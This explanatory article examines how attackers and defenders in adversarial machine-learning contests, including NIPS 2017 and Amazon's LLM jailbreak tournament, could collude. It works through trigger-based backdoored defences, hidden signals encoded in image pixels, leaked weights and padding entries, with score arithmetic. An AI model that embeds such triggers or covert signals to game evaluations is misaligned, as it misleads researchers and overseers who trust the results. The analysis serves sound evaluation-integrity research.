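# Collusion between attackers and defenders in adversarial machine-learning contests

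## What are attack-and-defence contests, and what is collusion in them?

An attack-and-defence contest is a machine-learning competition with two kinds of entry. An attack entry is a program that alters inputs, most often photographs, so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) puts them in the wrong category. A defence entry is a classifier meant to label those altered inputs correctly. The organisers run the attacks against the defences, count the mistakes and publish a ranking for each side. Google's Brain research group organised an early, large contest for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, with 156 attack entries and 107 defence entries in the final round.

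The format has since moved to language models. An attack entry is a bot that tries to talk a guarded model into harmful output, and the guarded model is the defence entry. Amazon ran such a contest among ten university teams in 2025 and scheduled a second for 2026, with a final in September, according to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) describes a platform that any attacking or defending project can connect to and receive head-to-head scores from.

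Researchers read a high defence score as a sign of robustness, meaning that the classifier keeps giving right answers under deliberate attack. In doing so, they assume that the two sides were trying to beat each other. Collusion is a secret agreement between the makers of an attack and the makers of a defence to help each other. The table of results then looks much the same, but the scores no longer measure what people think they measure. The published rules, papers and results of these contests contain no confirmed case of collusion, so any estimate of its effects has to come from the scoring formulas and arithmetic.

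### Adversarial examples and the limit epsilon

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), and Akiba retells it for a general audience in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*. A network correctly labels a photograph as a panda. After someone adds noise too faint for a person to see, the network labels the photograph a gibbon with very high confidence.

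Contests need a rule about how much an attack may change an image. Without one, an attack could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier would be correct to label it a gibbon. The usual rule sets a limit, epsilon (ε), on how much any pixel may change. A colour image stores three values for each pixel, for red, green and blue, normally on a scale from 0 to 255, and the limit applies to each value separately. With an epsilon of 16, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. In symbols, if x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

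In the 2017 contest, the organisers drew epsilon at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 (out of 255) for each batch of 100 images and passed the value to the attack program. If an attack changed an image by more than epsilon, they clipped the change to that limit.

It is not obvious that such small changes should matter. Goodfellow and his co-authors explain it with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can push every input value by ε in whichever direction moves the total the wrong way. Each push is tiny. But with n input values and an average weight of size m, the total moves by ε × m × n, and n for a photograph can run to hundreds of thousands. Neural networks are not linear, but they are close enough to it for the same trick to work. The authors' fast gradient sign method computes

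x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where J is the network's error on image x with true label y, and the gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the error grows. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an epsilon of 0.25, this single step left a simple classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker needs the network itself to compute that gradient. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' account of the NIPS contest, therefore sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker sees the model's code and weights. A black-box attacker does not, but may have query access, which means sending inputs to the model and observing its answers. An attacker with neither the weights nor query access has to make adversarial examples using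 their own model and hope that they fool the target. Many examples that fool one model also fool another, though the share varies from a few percent to nearly all, depending on the models and the data.

Contests have set this dial very differently:

- In the 2017 contest attackers could not query the defences at all.
- The follow-up a year later, which Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, set out, allowed 1,000 queries per image and returned only the model's final decision.
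- Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a fully white-box contest in which every defence is public. They also dropped epsilon, so that attackers could submit any picture whose content human judges agreed on.
- In the face-recognition contest of TUM's *SPARTA SAFAIR AI Contest*, attackers knew what data the defences had trained on but not which defensive technique they used.

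A defender can help an attacker by leaking a model's weights only if the contest keeps the defences secret. A team with a private copy of one defence can then make white-box attacks on it, while the other teams are limited to black-box attacks.

### Why researchers turned to contests

Researchers have a simple test for an ordinary machine-learning model: they count its errors on data held back from training. This works because the held-back data come from the same source as the training data. A defence has no equivalent test, because an attacker chooses the inputs and nobody knows beforehand how. If whoever designs a defence also chooses the attacks used to test it, a good result may only mean that those attacks were weak.

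In an early example of the difficulty, Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a network on adversarial examples, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the test used the same attack as the training, the fast gradient sign method. Kurakin and colleagues later wrote that a key drawback of this kind of training is its tendency to overfit to the particular attack used.

Brown and colleagues made the point more bluntly by deliberately building a worthless defence. It adds a little random noise to each image and rounds the classifier's outputs to exactly 0 or 1. The noise defeats attacks that search along the boundary between two categories, because the boundary keeps shifting. The rounding defeats attacks that estimate a gradient from small changes in the output, because the output no longer changes by small amounts. This defence completely stopped both of the pixel-altering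 attacks supplied for the contest's warm-up round, but an attacker who knew of the two tricks could work around them. The reverse problem arises with new attacks. *Guessing Smart* (2018), a paper by contestants in the 2018 challenge, says that researchers often test attacks on weak defences, test defences on weak attacks, and cherry-pick the results.

In a contest, researchers do not choose the attacks their defences face. Kurakin and colleagues argue that a contest simulates real security much better than self-evaluation does, because independent teams build the attacks, "with both the defense team and the attack team incentivized to win", though they rank it below a mathematical proof. Brendel and colleagues, one of whom had also organised the 2017 contest, were less enthusiastic about that contest because its attackers could not query the models. The attackers therefore had to make generic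 images, which are much simpler to defend against than attacks aimed at a specific model.

Both groups assume that an attacker who can break a defence will do so, and that a defender who can stop an attack will stop it. The case for contests over self-evaluation depends on this assumption about motives. A defence author who arranges for friendly attacks is choosing the opposition, as in self-evaluation, but the result now has the authority of an independent test.

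### The format and the score matrix

The 2017 contest had three tracks. Entrants in the non-targeted attack track tried to make classifiers give any wrong label, those in the targeted track tried to make them give one particular wrong label, and those in the defence track submitted classifiers. Everyone handed in programs, which the organisers ran on 5,000 secret images. Each attack produced one set of altered images, and every defence then labelled every set.

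The outcome is a score matrix, a table with one cell for each pairing of an attack with a defence. In the invented example below, each cell gives the percentage of images that the defence still labelled correctly after the attack altered them.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Defence 2 | 75 | 70 | 62 | 69 | 62 |
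| Defence 3 | 85 | 60 | 50 | 65 | 50 |

A defence's average score is its mean accuracy over all attacks, and its worst-case score is its accuracy against the single attack that hurts it most. For a defence d, a set of attacks A and N images, where a(Iₖ) is image k after attack a has altered it and yₖ is its true label, Kurakin and colleagues write the two scores as

average = (1 / |A|N) · Σₐ Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

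worst case = (1 / N) · minₐ Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ],

with the square brackets counting 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The two can disagree. Defence 1 has the best average in the table and the poorest worst case, because attack C gets through it more often than not. The 2017 organisers ranked entries by the average and worked out the worst case only afterwards, for information.

A non-targeted attack's score is the mean share of images on which it caused an error, calculated from the same cells by reading down each column. Attack C leads with 49.3%, followed by attack B with 30% and attack A with 16.7%.

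Amazon's contest used the same design, with fewer entries and more work per pairing. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of five attacking bots met each of five defending coding assistants in 200 scored conversations. Averages again decided the rankings, after adjustments for the variety of the attacks and the usefulness of the defences. An attacker's success rate can vary widely between defenders without anybody cheating. In the first tournament, the third-placed attacker succeeded in 79% of its conversations with one defender and in 1.5% with another.

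Some contests have outside entrants on only one side. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition in which people attacked models and defences that the researchers had selected, so attackers had no defending contestants to collude with.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion means secretly tuning an attack entry and a defence entry to each other to improve a contest result. Two teams can do this, or one team that enters both. The tuning must be secret to count as collusion, because designing an attack around a defence is fair if the attackers learned about the defence in a way open to every contestant. Security researchers also use the word in another sense. In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) use it for attackers who help one another, for example by sharing what one attack revealed so that the next one works better.

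Collusion takes two basic forms. In one, an attacker uses private knowledge to design an attack for a particular defence. For example, a defender might give the weights of an unpublished classifier to a friend in the attack track. In the other, a defender builds a classifier to fail against a partner's attack. The classifier labels images normally until it detects that attack, and then gives wrong answers.

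Suppose the makers of attack B and defence 3 collude in either way, and defence 3's accuracy against attack B drops from 60% to 0%. Every other cell stays the same. Attack B now causes errors on 20%, 30% and 100% of images, and its average of 50% wins the attack track, just ahead of attack C's 49.3%. Defence 3's average accuracy falls from 65% to 45%, but it was already last, so its rank doesn't change. Defence 3 is a sacrificial entry, meaning one submitted to raise a partner's score or lower a rival's rather than to win.

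Both forms of collusion produce the same zero in the table, but its meaning differs. If attack B's makers had the weights, the zero reflects a real weakness in defence 3 that any attacker with the same access might have found, but it gives the false impression that attack B is strong in general. If defence 3 fails on a prearranged signal, the zero is evidence only of the arrangement.

Attackers can also help defenders. Suppose the makers of attack C cooperate with defence 2, so that its accuracy against their attack rises from 62% to 66%. Its average rises from 69% to 70.3%, and it overtakes defence 1, whose makers have done nothing different. Attack C slips from 49.3% to 48% but still leads the attack track comfortably, so its makers lose no rank by helping. A three-by-three table exaggerates the effect because each cell makes up a third of an average. With a hundred entries in each track,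 it would make up a hundredth.

Teams can do such favours without hurting their own ranking because, as Sahai and colleagues say of the Amazon tournament, attackers and defenders are not ranked against each other. An attacking team competes for rank only with other attacking teams. It meets the defenders in every match but has no stake in where any of them finishes, so a deal between the two sides can benefit both.

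A single team could also collude without a partner by entering as both attacker and defender. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* let contestants play attacker, defender "or both", and in 2017 one team from Tsinghua University, TSAIL, won all three tracks. Nothing in the published descriptions of TSAIL's methods suggests that it tuned its entries to each other; its success shows only that one team can have strong entries on both sides. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* (2025) for its 2026 contest allowed a team to apply for both roles, but the company would assign it only one. That rule cannot prevent collusion between two separate teams.

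## How can an attack and a defence be built to help each other?

In the 2017 contest, the attack and defence programs never ran together. Kurakin and colleagues report that each program ran in a software container that isolated it from the outside world. The defence received only a set of pictures from the attack. Two partners therefore could not exchange messages after submitting, and had to build anything they wanted to agree on into the programs beforehand.

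Pictures passed only from attacks to defences, and every defence received the same ones, so an attack could not make an easier picture just for a friend's classifier. A defence, however, could be written to treat some pictures differently from others. Within these limits, a defence can fail on purpose, an attack can avoid fooling a friend's classifier, a defender can leak a model, and either side can enter extra programs.

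### A defence that fails on cue

To fail deliberately against a partner's attack, a defence needs a recognition signal, which is a feature of the image that shows it came from that attack. The attack then succeeds on nearly every image against that defence, and the defence's makers accept one bad result in their own scores. The partners need to share only the signal, so the attackers don't need the classifier's weights and the defenders don't need to know how the attack works.

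A defence that colludes with an attack has to fail by returning a wrong label, which looks like an ordinary mistake in the results. Crashing would not work, because Kurakin and colleagues counted a defence towards the attackers' scores only if it returned a label for every image, so a crash did not affect those scores. In the non-targeted track, the defence can return any of the 999 wrong labels. In the targeted track, it has to return the specific label the attack is aiming for. The organisers gave that label to the attack program but not to the defence, so the attack's signal to the defence has to include it.

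A very low score for a defence against one attack would not have looked strange in 2017. The five best defences by average score had worst-case scores between 6.8% and 29.2%, and nothing suggests that any of those failures was deliberate.

### Why recognition is cheap

Each photograph in the contest measured 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in total. A message naming one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, or ten yes-or-no choices, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each photograph therefore has nearly 27,000 colour values for each bit of the message.

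The limit on alterations hardly restricts an attack's ability to carry a message. Even at the smallest epsilon, 4, an attack can leave a value alone or move it by up to four steps in either direction, which gives nine possibilities for any value not close to 0 or 255. That is about 3.2 bits per value, so the whole image could in principle carry some 850,000 bits. A 10-bit message leaves almost all of that capacity for the attack itself. The organisers' clipping does not remove the message either, provided that the changes stay within epsilon.

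The signal must also not appear by chance, or the defence would fail against other teams' attacks too. If the signal consists of k features, and an unrelated image has each one with probability 1/2, independently of the others, then the image matches by chance with probability 1/2ᵏ. The 156 attacks in the final round each worked on 5,000 photographs, so they could produce at most 780,000 altered images. With k = 40, the expected number of chance matches among them is less than one millionth.

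These sums show how much room there is for a signal, though no published contest entry is known to have used it. They assume that every pixel value arrives intact, as it does when organisers pass image files from one program to another. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish these digital attacks from physical ones, in which a camera photographs an altered object and the light and angle affect the result. A signal would need more repetition to survive those effects. In a contest between chatbots, the signal could be an agreed phrase, and each program could identify the other because both send messages.

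### How this resembles a backdoor

A colluding defence would resemble a backdoored model, which somebody has trained to misbehave when the input contains a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The defence would classify ordinary images accurately but almost always fail on images containing the trigger, which outsiders would have no reason to guess. Security researchers already study backdoored models, and in a student competition, NYU (2020) gave entrants one and asked them to neutralise it. The judging criteria included accuracy on clean data, how often the backdoor still worked, and whether entrants could reconstruct the trigger and pick out the inputs that contained it.

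An ordinary backdoor usually harms the person who runs the model, who would remove the fault if they found it. In a contest, the model's maker put the fault there and wants to keep it, and the people harmed are the rival attackers and anyone who later relies on the results. Someone who plants an ordinary backdoor must also find a way to get the trigger to a model that somebody else controls, whereas contest organisers routinely deliver each attack's images to every defence.

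A colluding team can also make its defence respond to the attacker's signal without training anything. Contestants submit a whole program, so ordinary code can check for the signal before the image reaches the neural network. This is crude, and someone who read the code might notice it. A response trained into the weights is much harder to find, and theorists have proved that some backdoors can be made undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

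### An attack that spares its partner

An attacker can also help a defender. The attack fools the other classifiers but leaves the partner's classifier giving the right label, so the partner's score rises and the attacker gives up points against one defence. A strong attack helps the partner more than a weak one because it also lowers the scores of the partner's rivals.

One way is for the attackers to look for alterations that mislead other classifiers but don't change the partner's answer. They need a copy of the partner's model to do this. The other way is to put the right answer into the picture as a signal, which the defence reads and reports. The partners then have to share only the code for the signal.

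An attack program could supply an answer that a defence has trouble finding, because the attack receives the original photograph and the defence receives only the altered one. The organisers did not give attack programs the true labels, but they had produced those labels by running an existing classifier over the photographs and checking its answers by hand. An attack program that ran a similar classifier on the original photograph would rarely get the label wrong.

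In this arrangement, the trigger makes the classifier appear more accurate than it is, instead of causing errors as a backdoor trigger usually does. A test that counts how often a trigger causes errors would therefore miss the backdoor. The defence would lose this extra accuracy outside the contest, because a real attacker has no reason to encode the correct answer in the image.

### An attack computed from a private model

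In a contest where attackers are not supposed to see the defence models, a defender can give its model to a friendly attacker. This helps the attacker score higher, while the defender does worse against that one attack. A model is much larger to share than a secret signal, but neither program needs any special behaviour, so there is no trigger to find in either one.

How useful the leak is depends on how well attacks work without it. TSAIL's winning non-targeted attack in 2017 computed its alterations against eight known classifiers at once. An image that fools several models is more likely to fool an unfamiliar one. A team with access to a partner's private model could add it as a ninth and attack it directly.

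The leak should help an attacker more in the targeted track. TSAIL found that its targeted images did not transfer between models at all, and its winning entry there scored 40%, against 78% in the non-targeted track. Kurakin and colleagues write that an attacker who has the model and takes enough small steps almost always reaches the chosen label. They are describing white-box attacks in general, and some of the contest's defences may have been harder to break. For example, some defences make the gradient useless, so even an attacker who has the weights must find a way round that.

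Letting the attacker privately query the defender's model would often be enough, without sharing its weights. The attacker can use the answers to train a substitute, a copy that makes similar mistakes, and compute the attack on that copy.

Leaks can help defenders too. TSAIL's winning defence included a network that removes adversarial noise. The team trained it on 20,000 photographs altered with well-known attack methods. A team with a friend's unpublished attack could add images altered by that attack to the training set. Such training can overfit to one attack, which is usually a drawback but would help a colluding defender.

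### Entries that pad the field

Teams can submit extra attacks or defences that are meant to lose. Each extra classifier that fails when it detects a shared signal gives its partner's attack a win that rival attacks may not get, so the attacker's gain grows with the number of such entries. The classifiers all respond to the same signal and can otherwise be copies of public models.

A team can help a partner's defence by entering several attacks that barely change the photographs. Every defence scores well against them, but those that give up accuracy on ordinary pictures for robustness tend to score lower. Adding more of these attacks makes the average score depend more on ordinary accuracy, so a partner whose defence is strong there moves up the ranking. This can work without any signal between the attacks and the defence, because the partners only need to share the plan.

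Such entries would have been hard to tell from honest failures, because about half the entries in one track did worse than a simple attack the organisers supplied for comparison. That attack, the fast gradient sign method, was three years old and took only one step, and it came 44th out of 91.

A team can also enter an attack designed to damage one particular rival. The team needs to know something about the rival's defence to design this attack, and a partner can supply that information only if the rival has published its method or accidentally revealed it.

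### The Southampton programs

Contestants have built recognition signals and sacrificial entries in a different kind of contest, a tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and later described how they did it. In each round of this game, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of this game around 1980, in which every program played every other and the highest total won. Tit-for-tat, a program that starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, won both.

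Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao reran the tournament in 2004, and a team from the University of Southampton won. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the team's method. The team entered four groups of 28 programs, which made up 112 of the 223 entries. Each group had a leader. The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each opened with a fixed series of moves that identified it. When an ordinary member met its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member none. Ordinary members always defected against outsiders, which limited each outsider to at most 1 point a round.

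The leader did not have to play well against outsiders. The winning leader used plain tit-for-tat against them, a strategy that came only sixth in the team's simulations with a field of 18 programs and no helpers. When the team added a leader and two ordinary members to those 18, one of the three won 86% of the tournaments.

Recognition was harder for these programs than it would be for image classifiers. One version of the game had noise: now and then a program's move came out as the opposite of what it had chosen, one time in ten in the simulations. If an opening has L moves and each goes wrong with probability γ, both players get through it without a slip with probability

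(1 − γ)²ᴸ,

which for seven moves and γ = 0.1 is only 23%. A shorter opening would succeed more often, but unrelated programs would also produce it by accident more often. The team solved this with an error-correcting code, a way of adding redundancy so that the receiver can repair mistakes. Its seven-move opening tolerated one slip by each player, which raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72%. A partner's signal in an image file faces neither problem, having no noise to overcome and plenty of space.

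*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich of a rival team, reports that Southampton programs took the first three places in the league without noise, with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. The best program from outside the group scored 100,611. Slany and Kienreich were not certain that all 112 programs had worked as one group. They were at first suspicious that 112 is the smallest majority of 223, but came to think this a coincidence.

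According to the entrants, the rules allowed programs to work together. Rogers and colleagues write that the organisers explicitly invited people to enter more than one program and set no limit in 2004, and Slany and Kienreich add that the call for entries permitted cooperative strategies. The University of Southampton (2004) openly announced that its programs had won because they could "collude". The opening moves were secret but the use of teams was not, so the case is milder than collusion between an attacker and a defender who pretend to be opponents.

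Slany and Kienreich asked to enter more than 10,000 copies of a helper program under their own names, and the organisers admitted one. They also submitted two programs as an invented student in Romania, with deliberate spelling mistakes in the email. These programs secretly cooperated with their main group. By their account the organisers never noticed, and in 2005 one of the two came fifth. Slany had already entered a similar group in another tournament in 1988.

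After Southampton won, Bertram (2004) pointed out in *Iterated PD* that its helpers had systematically punished every outsider, including programs willing to cooperate. A commenter, John Quiggin, questioned the claim that the group had "won". Other competitors learned from the win, and many more researchers entered teams in 2005, although the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Southampton won the noisy league again, but in the league without noise, three of the top four programs came from different teams.

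Cosma Shalizi raised a more basic objection on his blog, in *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004). He thought the trick was very clever but said the helpers had no incentive to take part. A helper that recognised its leader and then defected would do better, so he doubted the arrangement could last outside a tournament.

### One team on both sides

Shalizi's objection also applies to a deal between two contest teams. A defender who has promised to fail on a signal can keep the signal but label the images correctly. The defence then scores better than it would have under the deal. The attacker finds out only when the organisers publish the results, and has little recourse. To make the deal, one team must first approach the other, which might report it, and offer something in return for the lost points.

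Southampton had none of these difficulties, because the same people wrote the helpers and the leaders. A team that enters both tracks of an attack-and-defence contest is in the same position and needs no accomplice. It can put the same signal into both programs, and it already has its own defence's weights when it writes its attack. It can also sacrifice whichever entry is less likely to win a prize.

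A team with this opportunity may not take it. For example, TSAIL's published list of the eight classifiers used in its non-targeted attack does not include its own defence.

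## How much can collusion change the scores, and what does it do to measured robustness?

In the 2017 contest, one colluding entry could have swapped several neighbouring places near the top of the rankings, but it could have changed the winning defence's score by less than one percentage point. These estimates come from arithmetic on the published results.

### The contest and its results

The organisers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset. They gave contestants 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. Kurakin and colleagues counted 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences in the final round. Each program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. Before the final deadline on 1 October, teams could enter three development rounds, in which the organisers ran every program and computed scores as they did in the final.

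The contest offered no prize money. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* promised the top entrants a talk or a poster at the conference. Akiba, whose team came fourth in the non-targeted track, writes that only the top four received an invitation to speak.

An attack earned one point for each image on which it fooled a defence, and a defence earned one point for each image it labelled correctly. The organisers then divided each total by the highest possible total. As before, a is an attack, d a defence, N the number of images, Iₖ an image and yₖ its true label. D is the set of defences, and tₖ the wrong label that a targeted attack must produce. The two attack scores are

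non-targeted attack = (1 / |D|N) · Σ_d Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

targeted attack = (1 / |D|N) · Σ_d Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ, tₖ)) = tₖ].

A non-targeted attack's score is the average share of images that it causes defences to misclassify. For a targeted attack, only images misclassified as the chosen class count. A defence's score is its average accuracy, as defined earlier, over both kinds of attack together.

The top five in each track were:

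| Rank | Non-targeted attack | Targeted attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL, 0.7816 | TSAIL, 0.4022 | TSAIL, 0.9532 |
| 2 | Sangxia, 0.7769 | Sangxia, 0.3688 | iyswim, 0.9235 |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun, 0.7740 | FatFingers, 0.3680 | Anil Thomas, 0.9148 |
| 4 | iwiwi, 0.7690 | Anil Thomas, 0.3646 | erko, 0.9120 |
| 5 | toshi_k, 0.7556 | WNP, 0.3479 | Stanford & Suns, 0.9106 |

TSAIL's members described their winning defence and released its code in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017). Nothing suggests wrongdoing by TSAIL or any other team in the table. The teams serve as examples here because their scores are public.

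### The weight of one entry

The organisers published each top entry's points and score. Dividing the points by the score gives the maximum possible points, and dividing that by 5,000, the number of images per opponent, gives the number of opponents counted. TSAIL's defence earned 691,044 points and a score of 0.953164, so its maximum was 725,000 points, or 145 attacks. TSAIL's non-targeted attack earned 410,363 points and a score of 0.781644, so its maximum was 525,000 points, or 105 defences. The other leading entries give the same two totals. Eleven attacks and two defences therefore seem to have dropped out of the scoring, presumably because the organisers counted only programs that processed every image.

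An attack's score is an average over 105 defences, so one colluding defence can add at most 1/105 to it, or 0.0095. A defence's score is an average over 145 attacks, so one colluding attack can add at most 1/145, or 0.0069. The real gain is usually smaller, because collusion adds only the points that the entry would not have won anyway. If an attack already fools a defence on 78% of the images, collusion can add only the other 22%, which raises the attack's score by 0.0021.

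In Amazon's five-against-five tournament, one pairing made up a fifth of an average before the organisers' adjustments.

### Which places were within reach

The next table compares some score gaps in the 2017 results with these limits. One pairing of an attack with a defence is worth up to 5,000 points. The last column gives the fewest extra entries that could close each gap, if every extra entry gave the lower-placed team the full 5,000 points and its rival none.

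| Places | Gap in score | Gap in points | Fewest helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack, 1st and 2nd | 0.0048 | 2,514 | 1 |
| Non-targeted attack, 4th and 5th | 0.0134 | 7,026 | 2 |
| Targeted attack, 1st and 2nd | 0.0334 | 17,555 | 4 |
| Targeted attack, 2nd and 3rd | 0.0007 | 391 | 1 |
| Defence, 1st and 2nd | 0.0296 | 21,489 | 5 |
| Defence, 4th and 5th | 0.0014 | 992 | 1 |

A single defence could have changed who won the non-targeted track. The defence that best resisted Sangxia's attack mislabelled 34.1% of the attack's images and labelled the other 3,294 correctly. If it had mislabelled those too, and treated every other attack as before, Sangxia would have gained more than the 2,514 points it needed to finish ahead of TSAIL.

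A defence newly entered to help one attacker would have had to resist rival attacks, because a defence that every attack beats raises all the attackers' scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. To overturn TSAIL's lead, an extra defence that always failed against Sangxia's attack would also have had to stop TSAIL's on more than half of the images. A copy of a public model would probably not have managed that. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won both attack tracks of a follow-up contest with nearly identical rules, found in *CAAD 2018* that TSAIL's attack fooled the strongest public adversarially trained classifier on 98.5% of images, though with a larger epsilon of 32.

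In the targeted track, FatFingers finished 391 points behind second place, which is less than 8% of what one defence could give an attack. A colluding defence might even have supplied those points without lowering its own score. A defence scores nothing for any wrong label, but a targeted attack scores only when the defence returns the target label, so a defence that would have got an image wrong anyway loses nothing by returning its partner's target. The attack could signal its own prediction of the correct label along with the target, so that the defence could detect when its answer was probably wrong.

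Stanford & Suns, the fifth-placed defence, labelled only 6.8% of images correctly against the attack that hurt it most. If it had labelled every image correctly against that attack, it would have gained 4,659 points and moved up to third.

TSAIL's lead in the defence track was much safer. Five new attacks could have put iyswim ahead only if its accuracy against them exceeded TSAIL's by an average of 86 percentage points. Changing existing attacks so that they no longer fooled iyswim would have helped much less, because its defence was already right 92% of the time, and overtaking TSAIL this way would have taken 57 attacks of average strength. Changing an existing attack so that it fooled TSAIL instead of iyswim could have shifted more than 5,000 points, but the attack would have had to break the strongest defence in the contest.

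Colluders also had to plan without knowing the final score gaps. The development rounds showed roughly where they stood, but every team could still improve its programs before the deadline. A cautious group would therefore have wanted more helpers than the minimum.

The order of the top attacks could change even when the underlying results did not. When one participant re-ranked the attacks with a method like PageRank, Google's system for ranking web pages, Akiba's team, iwiwi, rose from fourth to first. He takes this to mean that his team's attack was especially effective against the top defences.

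### Whether a team's own entries met

When a team entered both tracks, the organisers most likely included its own attack and defence among the pairs they scored. The scoring formulas make no exception for such pairs, and the organisers describe running every defence on every attack. Liao and colleagues also write that the organisers evaluated defences on "the attacks submitted by all teams". Akiba writes instead that a defence's score was its average accuracy on images from attacks "by other teams", but Akiba was explaining the contest to general readers and may have been speaking loosely.

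Collusion could not have changed the result for TSAIL's defence. TSAIL's two attacks could have given it at most 10,000 points, less than half of its lead over iyswim. In the non-targeted track, TSAIL's lead was smaller than the 5,000 points one defence could supply, so the points alone are not enough to determine whether collusion could have changed that result.

Sharma and colleagues' tests show no sign that TSAIL had fitted one of its entries to the other. When they ran TSAIL's attack against the two best defences of 2017, it fooled TSAIL's own defence on 69.9% of images and iyswim's on 71.5%. The rate against TSAIL's defence would have been near 100% if the defence had been designed to fail against that attack, or near zero if the attack had been designed not to fool it. The test does not reproduce the contest exactly, because it used seven steps of the attack instead of ten and doubled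 the largest epsilon.

Scoring a team's attack against its own defence can skew the results even if the team is honest. In *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, toshi-k describes entries that came fifth, ninth and 23rd in the three tracks, and says that the defence was one of those used to evaluate the attacks. A team that tests its attacks this way is likely to pick one that does well against its own defence, even if it never planned to collude.

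### Inflated robustness

Collusion can leave every team in its place and still make the defences look stronger. Suppose someone had entered 20 attacks that returned each photograph unchanged. If a defence has average s over the original 145 attacks and labels unaltered photographs correctly with frequency c, its new average is

(145s + 20c) / 165.

Sharma and colleagues measured the error rates of several 2017 defences on the 1,000 unaltered development images, which gives a value for c. TSAIL's defence misclassified 1.7% of them, so its average would have risen from 0.953 to about 0.957. Even with perfect accuracy on unaltered images, it would have reached only 0.959. The table also includes the runner-up and the organisers' best sample defence, a public classifier that ranked 56th.

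| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average score in 2017 | Average with 20 do-nothing attacks | Worst-case score, with or without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 98.3% | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.118 |
| iyswim | 97.1% | 0.924 | 0.929 | 0.252 |
| Organisers' sample | 96.5% | 0.773 | 0.796 | 0.019 |

The weakest of the three defences gains the most because real attacks cause it the most errors. Its error rate against the average attack would appear to fall from 22.7% to 20.4%, although the classifier had not changed. The ranking stays the same but the differences shrink, so a reader would conclude that defences in general are better than they are and that the choice between them matters less than it does.

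Twenty entries have only a modest effect in a field this large. Raising the sample defence to TSAIL's original score of 0.953 would have taken nearly 560 additional attacks that it survived on every image. A group could inflate a robustness score much more easily in a contest with few attackers.

Weak attacks raise defence scores whether or not they are weak on purpose. Many of the non-targeted attacks were weak, and defences were also scored against the targeted attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as much weaker than the non-targeted ones. A defence that averaged 95% would therefore have scored lower against only the best attacks.

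### Why averages and minima react differently

The worst-case score counts only the attack that hurt a defence most, so weak attacks don't affect it. TSAIL's defence had the best average score but classified only 11.8% of images correctly in its worst case. A defence by Rafael Moraes had the highest worst-case score, 0.536, and ranked 24th by average score, with 0.872.

A defence's worst-case score is its lowest accuracy against any attack, so if that is 11.8%, adding friendly attacks cannot raise it. Collusion can raise the score only by weakening or removing the attack that set it. If the makers of the attack that did the most damage to TSAIL had agreed to spare it, TSAIL's worst-case score would have risen only to its second-lowest accuracy. Colluders would also need to know in advance which attack would do the most damage, and its makers would have to agree.

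A single attack can lower a defence's worst-case score. If a rival had obtained a copy of Moraes's classifier and computed an attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, its average would have fallen by at most 0.0069, but its worst-case score would have dropped from the best in the contest to the worst possible. Had the organisers ranked defences by worst-case score, a rival with a leaked model could therefore have severely damaged a competitor's ranking.

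An attack tailored to one defence does less harm to the measurement of robustness than to the ranking. The weakness it exposes in an honest defence is real, so the lower score is the better estimate of what the classifier can withstand, even if a rival cheated to find that weakness. Brendel and colleagues compare the problem to cryptography and argue that the real test of a model is how well it withstands attacks designed specifically against it.

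Even without collusion, a worst-case score can be far too high, because it covers only the attacks that contestants entered. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the method behind TSAIL's winning defence with full access to the model. They reduced its accuracy to 0% with an epsilon of 4, the smallest the contest had used. Liao and colleagues had reported an accuracy of about 75% at that epsilon in a test they called white-box. As they acknowledged in a footnote, their attacks targeted only the classifier and ignored the network that cleans up images before classification. Athalye and Carlini used existing techniques to compute the gradient through both parts together.

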